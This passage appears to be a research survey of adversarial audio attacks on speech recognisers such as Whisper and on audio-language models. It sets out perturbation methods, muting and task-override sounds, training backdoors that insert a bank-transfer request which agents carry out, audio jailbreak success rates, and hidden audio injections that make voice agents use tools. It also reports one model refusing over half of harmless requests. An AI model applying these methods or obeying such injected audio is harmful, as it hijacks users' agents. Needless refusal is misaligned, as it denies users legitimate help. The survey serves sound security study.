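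Narrowing the frequency range alone, without the threshold filter, achieved little because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining range at about the same loudness.

### Training, voting and rebuilding

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, each labelled with what the speaker really said, so that the model learns to ignore perturbations. According to Hussain and colleagues, experience with images suggests that this resists adaptive attacks better than distorting the input does, but takes much more computation. Speech requires even more. At the few minutes per clip that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, making one example for each of 50,000 training clips would occupy a graphics card for months, and the examples go out of date as the model learns. Developers can use faster, weaker attacks instead, but then the model may learn to resist only those.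 Results with images also suggest that making a model more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary input. In their 2023 survey, Li and colleagues describe the benefit for speech as partial and say that stronger defences are needed. In 2026, researchers attacked versions of Whisper that had been hardened against adversarial examples.

Randomised smoothing leaves the perturbation in place and tries to reduce its effect by combining several transcripts. The defender makes many copies of a clip, adds different random noise to each and transcribes them all. For images, the defender takes a vote on a single label, but transcripts can differ in length, so their words must first be aligned. If three copies give "open the door", "open a door" and "open the floor", a vote on each word gives "open the door", even though two of the transcripts contain a mistake. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing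 for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) adapted the method to speech. Each copy requires another transcription. An attacker can respond by searching for a perturbation that survives the noise on average, as Carlini and Wagner had already done for faint noise by making the perturbation louder. Stronger noise should make this harder, but noise also makes ordinary speech harder to recognise.

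Defenders can also clean a suspect clip with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic audio by removing a little noise at a time. They add enough noise to bury the perturbation, then have the model reconstruct the speech. Wang and colleagues called this defence promising in 2023. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, while too much lets the model replace the speaker's words with other plausible ones. As with the mel spectrogram, a convincing test requires an attacker who includes the reconstruction in the search for a perturbation.

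### What an audible attack is worth

Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that no recogniser can stop every attack, because an attacker with no limit on loudness can replace the clip with a recording of the spoken command, which a speech-controlled system will carry out. They therefore accept that some attacks will succeed, and try to make sure people can hear them.

Making an attack audible removes much of its danger. An owner who hears something odd can look at the phone and cancel the command, and if the command is hidden in a song, listeners would complain about the noise. In a listening test, 355 people recruited online found the attacks on Dompteur significantly noisier than those on unmodified Kaldi. The clips were the cleanest that had worked at $\Phi = 12$, which makes the result more convincing. But participants rated sound quality with the original available for comparison, which a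 bystander would not have.

Listeners can also hear the noise without suspecting an attack. When music was the host clip, the few successful attacks at $\Phi = 12$ left the music about 2 decibels above the perturbation. CommanderSong's loudspeaker versions had a similar ratio, though the two studies measured it differently, and listeners who noticed the noise in those versions mostly blamed the equipment. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their long-term aim is a recogniser so close to human hearing that any successful perturbation would have to sound like the planted command.

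An attack that people could hear can still succeed when nobody is listening. A phone in an empty room will respond to a loud command as readily as a quiet one, and a service that transcribes uploaded files may process thousands of hours of audio that nobody hears. For these uses, a defence is useful only if it blocks the attack or raises an automatic alarm. Louder perturbations may even help the attacker, since they were the ones that sometimes transferred to commercial recognisers.

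A device can also use liveness detection, which looks for differences between a loudspeaker and a human vocal tract, for example by using several microphones, and rejects anything that seems to be a recording. This would block even a clear spoken command from a television. Wang and colleagues note that it cannot recover what the user said if an attacker has altered it. It also cannot protect a transcription service, because the service's legitimate input consists of recordings.

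## 2022–2026: Whisper and other large speech recognisers

Academic speech recognisers were typically trained on about 1,000 hours of transcribed speech. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio and its accompanying transcripts. The recordings covered many speakers, rooms and microphones. About 117,000 hours were in languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with an English translation. Many of the transcripts were poor, so the researchers tried to remove those produced by other speech recognisers, identifying them by signs such as a complete lack of commas.

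OpenAI also published the weights of the models, which have between 39 million and 1.55 billion parameters. Anyone can therefore build a product on Whisper or compute its gradients, which made white-box attacks possible on a widely used recogniser.

### A decoder that writes text

DeepSpeech and other CTC models assign a letter or a blank to each slice of sound. Whisper instead has an encoder, which processes up to 30 seconds of audio at once, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole transcript $y$ is

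$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{T}) = \prod_m P(y_m \mid y_{<m},\, x,\, \mathcal{T})$$

where $x$ is the audio, $\mathcal{T}$ the task and $y_{<m}$ the text written so far. Because each choice depends on the earlier text as well as the sound, the decoder can use context to work out an unclear word. It can also write things that nobody said. Early versions tended to add plausible but wrong names for the speakers, because many of the training transcripts included names.

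Special tokens control the decoder. A start token, a language token and a task token come before the first word, and the task is either transcription or translation into English. When the speech ends, the decoder produces an end token and stops. These tokens are in the same vocabulary as ordinary words, and the decoder selects the end token by the same calculation as any word, although no natural sound corresponds to it.

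### Noise is not an attacker

Whisper's test results gave good reason to expect it to be robust. Radford and colleagues compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier recogniser, that matched its 2.7% error rate on clearly read audiobooks. Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on other collections of speech. It also beat 14 other models when pub noise came within 10 decibels of the speech, though many of them outperformed it in quiet conditions. On 25 varied recordings, its error rate was only about one percentage point above that of the best professional transcription service. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, credits this robustness to the size and variety of the training data.

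But coping with noise is different from coping with an attacker. Suppose a model's score for the right word is equally sensitive to each of $n$ audio samples, by an amount $g$, and noise shifts every sample up or down by $\varepsilon$. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so the score typically changes by about $g\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who knows the gradient can make every shift lower the score, for a total of $g\varepsilon n$. One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so the attacker's noise can lower the score by about 126 times as much as random noise of the same loudness typically changes it. Real recognisers are not this simple, but the example explains why even an enormous collection of noisy recordings, which almost never contains the worst combination of shifts, may not prepare a model for an attack.

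Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, confirmed that Whisper had this weakness. They used perturbations that greatly increased its errors, or made it transcribe a sentence they had chosen, at signal-to-noise ratios of 35 to 45 decibels. At those levels the speech has roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times the power of the perturbation. The pub noise that Whisper handled better than its rivals was at least 25 decibels louder. Olivier and Raj also attacked Whisper's language detection, a step that older single-language recognisers did not need.

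### A sound that silences Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a universal perturbation that would suit live speech: one short sound that would make Whisper return an empty transcript whenever it came before speech. They searched for the sound $a$ that makes the end token the most likely first output across many recordings $x_j$:

$$\max_a \prod_j P(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x_j)$$

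The symbol $\oplus$ means that one sound follows the other. The sound found by the search lasts 0.64 seconds, is quieter than typical speech and probably sounds like static. The researchers found a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models. When they added these sounds to audiobook recordings not used in the search, the models produced no text in 97.8% to 99.7% of cases. Random sound of the same length had no effect.

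Most of the failures were on long recordings, and even those transcripts became much shorter. The sounds also worked on at least 92% of clips from three other collections, including TED talks and BBC programmes. They were less reliable when the model was translating. The sound for the smallest multilingual model silenced 99.9% of translations from French, but the one for the medium model silenced only 10.5%.

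None of the sounds worked on a different size of Whisper, with a 0% success rate in all six pairs that Raina and colleagues tested. They argue that every model has to learn roughly the same sound for a word such as "boy", because people say it aloud, but each can represent the end token differently. In the smallest model, the tokens most similar to the end token include "Male" and "Pro", and in the medium one "Everyone" and "sound". Searching on several models at once helped only partly. A sound made for four English-only models silenced two of them over 95% of the time and had no effect on the other two.

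Someone could use such a sound to get hate speech past automatic moderation, or to protect a private recording from automatic transcription. The experiments added it directly to audio files, so they don't show that it would work through a loudspeaker.

### A sound that changes the task

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used a similar method to override the task token. An attacker who controls only the audio cannot replace the "transcribe" token with "translate". But the decoder also depends on the audio, so the researchers searched for a sound that makes it write what it would have written with the other token:

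$$\max_a \prod_j P\big(y_j^{\text{translation}} \mid a \oplus x_j,\ \mathcal{T} = \text{transcribe}\big)$$

With French speech and the medium-sized Whisper, a sound as short and quiet as the muting one switched about 43% of clips to English. A louder version switched 62%, and a version lasting 5.12 seconds switched 98%. For this last version, the researchers allowed sample values of up to 2. Ordinary audio samples lie between −1 and 1, so this effectively set no limit on loudness, and the headline 98% result does not come from a hidden sound.

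Almost every clip came out entirely in French or entirely in English, and the English was about as good as in Whisper's normal translation mode. The strongest sound also produced English for over 95% of German, Russian and Korean clips, but the translations were worse. For 167 Russian clips, Whisper's output began with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appeared in only one of its normal translations. The added sound had apparently come to resemble those words.

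Neither sound lets an attacker choose the sentence Whisper outputs, but switching the task is still a new kind of attack because the sound overrides a setting the operator chose. Whisper has only two such tasks, which limits the harm, but models that follow open-ended instructions have many more.

### Three answers on transfer

The reviews of 2020 and 2021 disagreed about whether an attack on one recogniser works on another. Three studies from 2026 tested this again with much larger models, and their results also seem to conflict at first.

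Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to garble the transcript of live speech. Their program takes the first one to four seconds and uses a language model to predict the next words. It then generates a perturbation with a hundredth of the speech's power, to play over three seconds of the speech that follows. They built the attack on wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model that works directly from the waveform. At best, it raised the model's word error rate from 2% to 35.6%.

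The researchers then tested the same perturbations on other models, using 12 combinations of listening time and delay. On HuBERT, a CTC model of similar design, the error rate rose from 2% to an average of 11.3%. On Whisper-small it rose only from about 4% to 4.4%. It made no difference when the researchers built the attack on HuBERT, gave it the actual words instead of the prediction, or used one fixed perturbation for every clip. The median error rate within the three seconds under attack was zero, so the average over whole clips was not hiding widespread damage there.

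Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder repairs the damage from context, helped by the clean speech on both sides. Whisper also works from the strength of each frequency band, not the raw waveform. These explanations are plausible, but the attack may also have been weaker than it looked. The researchers compared it with a standard gradient attack that could use the whole recording, but that attack reached only 17% on wav2vec 2.0. It should have done at least as well as an attack that has to guess, so it was probably far from its best. A stronger attack might also do more to Whisper.

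Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, reached nearly the opposite result by changing speech in a different way. They did not add noise to the waveform. They used WavLM, a model that has learned to describe speech from large amounts of audio, to turn a recording into a series of features. They altered these features and had a vocoder, a program that generates sound from features, produce a new recording:

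$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert} \le 0.1$$

Here $E$ extracts the features, $V$ is the vocoder, and the limit keeps the change to at most a tenth of the features' overall size. The search tried to find the $\delta$ that made the correct transcript least likely on Whisper-small, with a penalty for jitter and excess high frequencies.

Whisper-small's error rate rose from 4.75% to 75.4%. The same resynthesis without the attack gave only 6.6%, so resynthesis alone did not cause the rise. The recordings also worked on models not used in the search, with error rates of 53.0% on Whisper-large, 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0. Ordinary waveform attacks made on Whisper-small mostly transferred poorly to the two CTC models, which agrees with what Xie and colleagues found in the other direction.

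The new recordings also worked well against defences. On four versions of Whisper-small hardened by adversarial training, they caused error rates of 67% to 71%, compared with 30% to 39% for the best waveform attack. The muting sound, which had silenced the unmodified model almost every time, had very little effect on the hardened ones. Against WaveGuard, the feature attack had a much smaller advantage, scoring 57.0% to the best waveform attack's 55.4%. None of the attacks was adapted to the defences, so the waveform results probably make the defences look stronger than they are.

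Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of 5.5%. They judged 86% of pairs of original and altered clips to be indistinguishable. In a small over-the-air test with 100 sentences, the recogniser's error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered recordings played the same way.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, studied a more common situation, in which an organisation fine-tunes a public model (trains it further) on its own recordings and keeps the result private. Without querying the private models, they made perturbations on four public models, two of them versions of Whisper. They then tested the perturbations on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The speech had at least 500 times the power of the perturbation. The private models' average error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours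 of speech did not remove the problem.

The table gives word error rates under attack. Without an attack, the models in the first five rows get at most about 5% of words wrong on similar speech.

| Study | Attack made on | Tested on | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 11.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | 4.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-large | 53.0% |
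| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | HuBERT | 39.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1% |
| Nafez and colleagues | Public models | Their fine-tuned versions | 92.6% |

### What reconciles them

Much of the conflict can be explained by how closely the two models are related. A fine-tuned model starts from the finished public model and usually changes only a little, so it keeps most of the same weaknesses. Abdullah and colleagues, by contrast, trained each of their DeepSpeech copies from scratch. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are less closely related, and Whisper differs from both in its input, training and decoder.

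The kind of change also matters, because a waveform perturbation can exploit quirks of one model's calculations, whereas a change to general speech features is more likely to affect something that many recognisers use. WavLM is also closely related to HuBERT, which may have helped the feature attack transfer between them. It would be useful to know whether feature changes made on a CTC model can fool Whisper, since the successful transfers between designs all went the other way. The attacks also differed in how much audio they could alter, since Liao's and Nafez's could change a whole recording and Xie's could change only three seconds.

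The main limitation is that all three studies measured only transcription errors. None tried to make a second model transcribe a chosen sentence, which is harder. A high error rate could ruin captions, but it would not give an attacker control of a voice assistant. The 2026 results therefore do not overturn the 2020 finding that quiet, targeted perturbations rarely transfer.

### Protecting a private copy

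The link between a public model and its private versions also tells the defender what to expect. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned models on perturbations made against the public model, mixed with others that used the gradients of both models. Their training minimises

$$\ell\big(f_t(x),y\big) + \lambda_1\,\ell\big(f_t(x+\delta),y\big) + \frac{\lambda_2}{d}\,\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\rVert^2$$

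where $f_t$ is the private model and $y$ the correct transcript. The last term compares $h_t$, the private model's internal description of the altered clip, with $h_b$, the public model's description of the clean one, across $d$ numbers. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of each part.

This defence cut the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. An adaptive attacker can apply the same defence to a copy of the public model, using other recordings, and then attack that copy. In tests on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, this raised the error rate to between 37% and 49%, so the defence helps but leaves a serious weakness.

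### Commands planted during training

An attacker who can tamper with a recogniser's training can make it respond to unaltered sound, usually by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger is present. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used everyday sounds as triggers and reached nearly 100% success by poisoning 5% of the training samples. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used a person's natural voice. They fine-tuned models to recognise speakers, then trained them to output "I am hacked" whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On new recordings of Dench, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in NVIDIA's Parakeet, with false alarms for 1.7% and 0% of clips from other speakers.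 In another test, the compromised recogniser added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript, and language-model agents carried it out in up to 87.5% of cases. The agents received the transcript as their user's own instruction, so they had little basis for rejecting it. Checking the audio for perturbations would not detect the attack, because there are none. However, the attacker needs access to the model's training, and further fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor. The backdoor also nearly doubled Whisper-medium's error rate on one standard collection of ordinary speech, from 6.7% to 13.2%, which could reveal the tampering.

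## 2023–2026: Language models that listen, spoken jailbreaks and the first hidden instructions

Whisper can only transcribe or translate speech, while an audio-language model accepts almost any request, such as summarising a meeting, naming a tune or holding a conversation. Some can also call tools. Developers usually build an audio-language model by extending a text model to accept sound, and an attacker's options depend on how they connect the audio input to the text model.

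### How sound enters a language model

In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of connection. Chen and colleagues, whose audio clips made commercial voice agents send email, add a hybrid kind.

| Design | What reaches the language model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A transcript from a separate speech recogniser | ASTA |
| Discrete tokens | A series of sound codes, which the model handles like words | SpeechGPT, GLM-4-Voice, Moshi |
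| Continuous features | Lists of numbers from an audio encoder, converted to the form the model uses for words | Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN, Voxtral-Mini |
| Hybrid | Both sound codes and continuous features | Kimi-Audio |

In a cascade, the language model never receives the sound itself, so a tone of voice or a background noise can affect it only by changing the transcript. An attacker therefore has to fool the recogniser, as in the earlier attacks, or say something that would also work as typed text. The developer can check the transcript before the model acts on it. But cascades are slow and lose information, such as whether the speaker sounds upset, so developers have moved towards the other designs.

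Continuous features help an attacker who knows the model's parameters. Every step from the waveform to the reply is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients back to the waveform, as Carlini and Wagner did with DeepSpeech.

Discrete tokens break this chain. For each slice of sound, the tokeniser compares the features $e_t$ with the entries $c_k$ of a fixed codebook and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

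$$z_t = \arg\min_k \lVert e_t - c_k \rVert$$

Suppose the features were a single number and the codebook contained 1, 2 and 3. A slice at 2.2 gets code 2. Nudging it to 2.3 still gives code 2, so the reply stays the same and the gradient is zero. Past 2.5 the code jumps to 3, but the gradient at 2.2 doesn't show that a jump is coming or whether it would help.

Rounding, one of WaveGuard's distortions, posed a similar problem, and attackers solved it by ignoring the rounding when they computed the gradient. That shortcut fails here because the language model looks up each code in its own table, whose entries have a different length from the sound features. *AdvWave* (2024) describes a two-phase solution. The program first searches for tokens that produce the desired reply, as if the attacker could set them directly, and then for a waveform that the encoder turns into those tokens. Chen and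 colleagues instead replace the single code with a weighted mixture of codes when computing the gradient. Tokens therefore make an attack harder to compute but do not prevent it.

### Sound as data and sound as instruction

Older attacks were designed to make a speech recognizer produce a particular line of text, which a separate program then acted on. Attacks on audio-language models target the model's reply or action. The attacker may want dangerous information, a false answer, a refusal or a tool call, and many different replies can count as success. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge the replies, which adds a source of error that checking for an exact transcript did not have.

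These models also have no firm boundary between the material they process and the instructions they follow. Suppose a user uploads a recorded meeting and asks for a summary, and somebody in the recording says "email the minutes to Anna". The model should treat this as something to summarise, although the same words would be a request if the user said them in a voice chat. It receives both as the same kind of input and has to tell them apart from context.

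A user attempting a jailbreak writes the whole request and can keep trying until something works, while a third party attempting an audio prompt injection controls only the recording, does not know what the user will ask and has to keep the user from noticing the attack.

Safety training also gives less protection against injection, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a web search or an email is usually harmless in itself. Chen and colleagues point out that a hijacked model can comply with its safety policy and still harm the user.

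### The first hidden instructions

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues were the first to hide instructions for multimodal language models in sounds. They attacked two open models, LLaVA, which takes images, and PandaGPT, which takes images and sounds. In their scenario, the attacker emails the victim an audio clip or puts it on a web page, and the victim asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot needs no internet access because the victim gives it the clip.

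Two simple approaches failed. Adding a spoken instruction to the clip did not work, probably because PandaGPT had not learned to follow speech. The researchers also considered making the model's internal representation of a sound match that of a written instruction. But the sound encoder and the text model came from different developers and represent their inputs so differently that no sound's representation comes close to the text's. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole clip into one list of numbers, the same size as the list its language model uses for a single token.

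They succeeded by targeting the model's reply:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(q,\; x+\delta),\; y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the host clip, $q$ the user's question and $y$ the reply the attacker wants. The attacker does not know $q$, so the search uses likely questions. For each token of $y$ in turn, the search gives the model the earlier tokens as if the model had already written them.

This controls a single reply. In one demonstration, PandaGPT answered a question about a sound with a phishing message. A chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues influenced later replies by planting a first reply in which the chatbot said it would follow a certain instruction. That statement stayed in the history, and the model tended to act on it when the user asked something else. In the audio example, the instruction was to mention Italy in its answers. The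 perturbation left enough of the original sound for the model to keep discussing it.

The attack was far from a practical threat. The user could read the planted instruction in the first reply. The researchers set no limit on the size of the perturbation and did not try to make it inaudible. They needed access to the model's parameters, and they presented a few examples without success rates. For sounds, they always opened by asking the model to describe the sound, so the examples give little evidence about other questions. Chen and colleagues later reused the idea of planting an instruction in the model's own reply, but they had to solve two further problems, making the perturbation hard to notice and not knowing what the user would ask.

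### Jailbreaks compared on ten models

Between 2024 and 2026, most research on attacks against audio-language models concerned jailbreaks. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) sort these by what the attacker changes: the words, how they are spoken, the recorded waveform, or the model's internal representation of the sound.

They then tested five attacks on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. A language model judged whether each reply gave real help, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators.

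| What the attacker changes | Versions tried | Success | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7.1% | 3 s |
| Words: common jailbreak phrasing | 1 | 17.6% | 11 s |
| Words: harmless tasks around the request | 1 | 16.5% | 11 s |
| Words: role play | 1 | 37.6% | 12 s |
| Voice: language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed | Up to 20 | 45.8% | 75 s |
| Waveform: for example pitch, noise, echo and compression | Up to 20 | 22.3% | 58 s |

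The two attacks that tried up to 20 versions of a request counted as successful if any version worked, which gave them an advantage over the others. Changing the voice also included translating the request into one of nine other languages. A model may refuse a request in English but comply in Korean even when the user types it, so the voice attack's 45.8% success rate does not measure a weakness in audio alone. The waveform attack, which kept the request in English, succeeded half as often with the same number of versions.

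The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | No attack | Role play | Voice | Waveform | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 5% | 55% | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 45% | 24% | 1% | 25% |
| Voxtral-Small | 19% | 86% | 66% | 40% | 1% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 9% | 12% | 6% | 56% |

Role play often worked against Qwen3-Omni and changes to the waveform hardly ever did, while Audio Flamingo 3 was vulnerable to distorted sound but mostly resisted role play. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could badly misjudge either model. MOSS-Audio-4B appears the safest of the four, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests.

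Feng and colleagues did not test commercial models, real voices or sound played over the air. They also left out computed perturbations, the method closest to the older attacks on speech recognisers.

### Text jailbreaks read aloud

An attacker can have a speech synthesiser read out a jailbreak written for a text model. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well text-based safety training carries over to speech in *JALMBench*, giving 12 models 246 plain harmful requests in both spoken and typed form. On average, 21.5% of the spoken requests and 17.0% of the typed ones succeeded, so the training carried over largely but not completely.

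Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete tokens preserve a text model's safety better than continuous features do. The evidence is hard to interpret because two of the three token-based models they tested, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, were relatively poor at understanding speech and may have failed to fulfil some harmful requests because they misunderstood them.

Researchers do not all agree that attacks designed for audio work better than text jailbreaks read aloud. Peng and colleagues found that they generally do, with AdvWave the strongest at 96.2%. But in the version of AdvWave they used, GPT-4o rewrites the request over 30 rounds before a synthesiser reads it. The AdvWave result is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of wording, although they classify the attack as audio-originated.

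Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Curse* that text jailbreaks read aloud matched or beat most of the audio attacks they tried on five models, though they did not include AdvWave. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied. A jailbreak based on persuasion averaged 0.82 when typed and 0.70 when read aloud. The four audio attacks averaged between 0.23 and 0.62.

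Their explanation is that developers train these models to represent speech and text with the same meaning in the same way. If the two representations are close, the replies must be similar too:

$$\big|P_{\text{audio}} - P_{\text{text}}\big| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a harmful reply, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's internal representations of the spoken and typed versions differ. In a cascade with a perfect recogniser, $D$ is zero, so a jailbreak works equally well spoken or typed.

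For the persuasion jailbreak on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the researchers estimated $D$ at 0.02, which allows a difference of at most 0.1 between the typed and spoken scores. The measured scores were 0.84 and 0.75. Another jailbreak relied on text formatting, which speech conveys poorly. Its $D$ was 3.33, too large for the formula to set a useful limit, and its score fell from 0.62 typed to 0.36 spoken. This is only a rough check, because the scores are not probabilities and $D$ is itself an estimate.

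If the explanation is right, a model that gets better at understanding speech will inherit more of its text model's weaknesses. It should also inherit more of the text model's ability to refuse, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### When only the delivery changes

A weakness is specific to audio if the model's answer changes while the words stay the same. Qian and Li (2026) tested for this in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* by having one synthetic voice speak the same requests in different ways. They equalised the loudness and kept only the 95 requests that transcribed accurately.

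| Delivery | Harmful replies from Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 of 95 |
| Fast | 32 of 95 |
| Angry | 35 of 95 |
| Panicked | 38 of 95 |

Emotional wording in a flat voice succeeded with only 11 of the 95 requests, so the panicked delivery mattered more than panicked language. A cascade should largely avoid this weakness, because its language model would receive nearly the same transcript each time. GPT-4o was more resistant. Even when a request counted as successful if any of six deliveries worked, 15 of 95 succeeded, compared with 44 for Qwen2-Audio.

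Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, found that delivery alone had almost no effect on two commercial models. An urgent voice raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 300 requests, those increases amount to about two and four extra successes, which could easily be due to chance.

Delivery mattered more when the request was inside a jailbreak made of nested stories. GPT-4o Realtime complied with 44% of these requests when typed, 48% when spoken in a neutral voice and 58% when spoken in the most effective of five other styles. Choosing the best style after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, but all five were more effective than the neutral voice. In a small check with human speakers and 20 requests, an authoritative delivery also worked better than a plain one. Both commercial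 models are now several generations old, so current products may behave differently.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, the same stories worked 99% of the time when typed and at most 85% when spoken. Only 13% of the model's failures were refusals. In the rest, it stopped early, repeated itself or did both, so the lower success rate was not due to greater caution about speech.

A jailbreak can succeed even when the model has detected the danger. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined models layer by layer during audio jailbreaks. They found that the middle layers still contained information about the risk, but the later layers did not turn it into a refusal. They used this finding to build a defence.

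### Computed sounds and the shared encoder

Attackers can also use the model's gradients to compute a jailbreak, much as Carlini and Wagner computed audio that would be transcribed as a phrase they chose. Feng and colleagues review several such attacks. Some add a perturbation to a spoken request or attach a fixed piece of sound to it. Others use interference that resembles natural background noise, or hide a harmful request inside a harmless-sounding clip. These attacks exploit how the model processes sound, unlike text jailbreaks read aloud. A harmless-sounding clip is mainly useful to a third party, since users attacking their own chatbot have little need to disguise the request.

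Computing such a sound normally requires the parameters of the whole model, which companies often keep secret. But many products combine a private language model with a public audio encoder, such as Whisper's. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, therefore looked for a universal perturbation using the encoder alone. They made a synthetic recording of a command, $x_{\text{cmd}}$, and searched for a perturbation that makes the encoder's output for any clip resemble its output for the command:

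$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(E_t(x+\delta),\,E_t(x_{\text{cmd}})\big)\Big)\right] \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le 0.02$$

$E_t$ is the encoder's output for slice $t$, and the cosine is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not feasibly match representations because they were comparing a sound with written text. Ziv and colleagues compared two sounds, both processed by the same encoder. At the speed they report, the full search of 30,000 steps would take about an hour on one graphics card.

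They computed the perturbations from audiobook recordings and tested them on Qwen2-Audio with 1,000 new clips from each of three collections. On average, the attack succeeded 92.6% of the time for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen". Random noise with the same limit never worked. "Hey Qwen" did worst on one-second clips, which leave little room for the perturbation.

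The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model transcribed the command word for word, although for "Hey Qwen" they also accepted similar spellings such as "Quinn". The experiment is therefore closer to the older attacks on speech recognisers than its title suggests. It involved no door or tool, and none of the three phrases required the model to break a safety rule, so the results do not support the researchers' claim that the attack overcomes safety training.

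The perturbation may also be audible, and Ziv and colleagues report no listening test. For a clip that peaks at half of full scale, their limit of 0.02 corresponds to −28 decibels on Carlini and Wagner's measure, slightly louder than Carlini and Wagner's average. Ziv and colleagues fed the clips in as files and tested only one model, so they could not check whether one perturbation works on many products that share the encoder. That possibility is the main reason to worry about an encoder attack.

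## 2026: Hidden audio that makes voice agents act

Ziv and colleagues only got a model to write out a command. Three studies from 2026 came closer to attacking a working voice agent. In one, the sound reaches the agent in a recording that the user submits. In another, a loudspeaker plays it while the user is talking, and the third uses near-ultrasound.

### An altered recording

Chen and colleagues used a method called AudioHijack to make commercial agents search the web, download files and send email. In their scenario, a user asks an assistant about a recording, such as a podcast, that somebody else has altered. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* gives the example of someone playing malicious audio on a Zoom call whose recording later goes to an AI transcription service.

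Like Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023, Chen and colleagues alter audio so that the model begins its reply with words the attacker chose. If the reply starts by agreeing to search the web, the model will probably go on to call the search tool. This works even on models that cannot follow spoken instructions, because the altered audio does not have to contain any speech.

### How the search works

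Discrete tokens leave the attacker without a gradient, so the program computes one from a weighted mixture of codes. The weight of each code depends on its distance from the slice of sound:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((-\lVert e-c_k\rVert + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((-\lVert e-c_j\rVert + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $e$ is the slice, $c_k$ a codebook entry, $g_k$ a random number and $\tau$ a constant that controls how evenly the weights spread. (The paper prints the logarithm of the negative distance, which is undefined, so the formula here is the usual form of the technique, known as Gumbel-Softmax.) In the earlier example with codebook entries 1, 2 and 3, if $\tau = 1$ and the random numbers are left out, a slice at 2.2 gives the three codes weights of 19%, 52% and 29%. At 2.3 the weights are 18%, 49% and 33%. Code 2 still has the largest weight, but the weight of code 3 has grown, so the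 program can compute whether moving further towards code 3 would help. When the program runs the model, it still uses a single code, as the real system does.

To cope with the unknown request, the search averages over many likely ones, just as earlier attackers averaged over many rooms. Chen and colleagues also noticed a difference between the clips that worked with an unfamiliar request and those that failed. Each time a language model writes a token, it spreads a fixed total of attention over all the earlier tokens, and tokens with more attention have more influence on the next one. When an attack failed, the user's request had drawn attention away from the altered audio. The researchers therefore measured the share of attention that the audio receives,

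$$W = \text{mean over the model's layers and heads of}\;\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in A} w_{ij}$$

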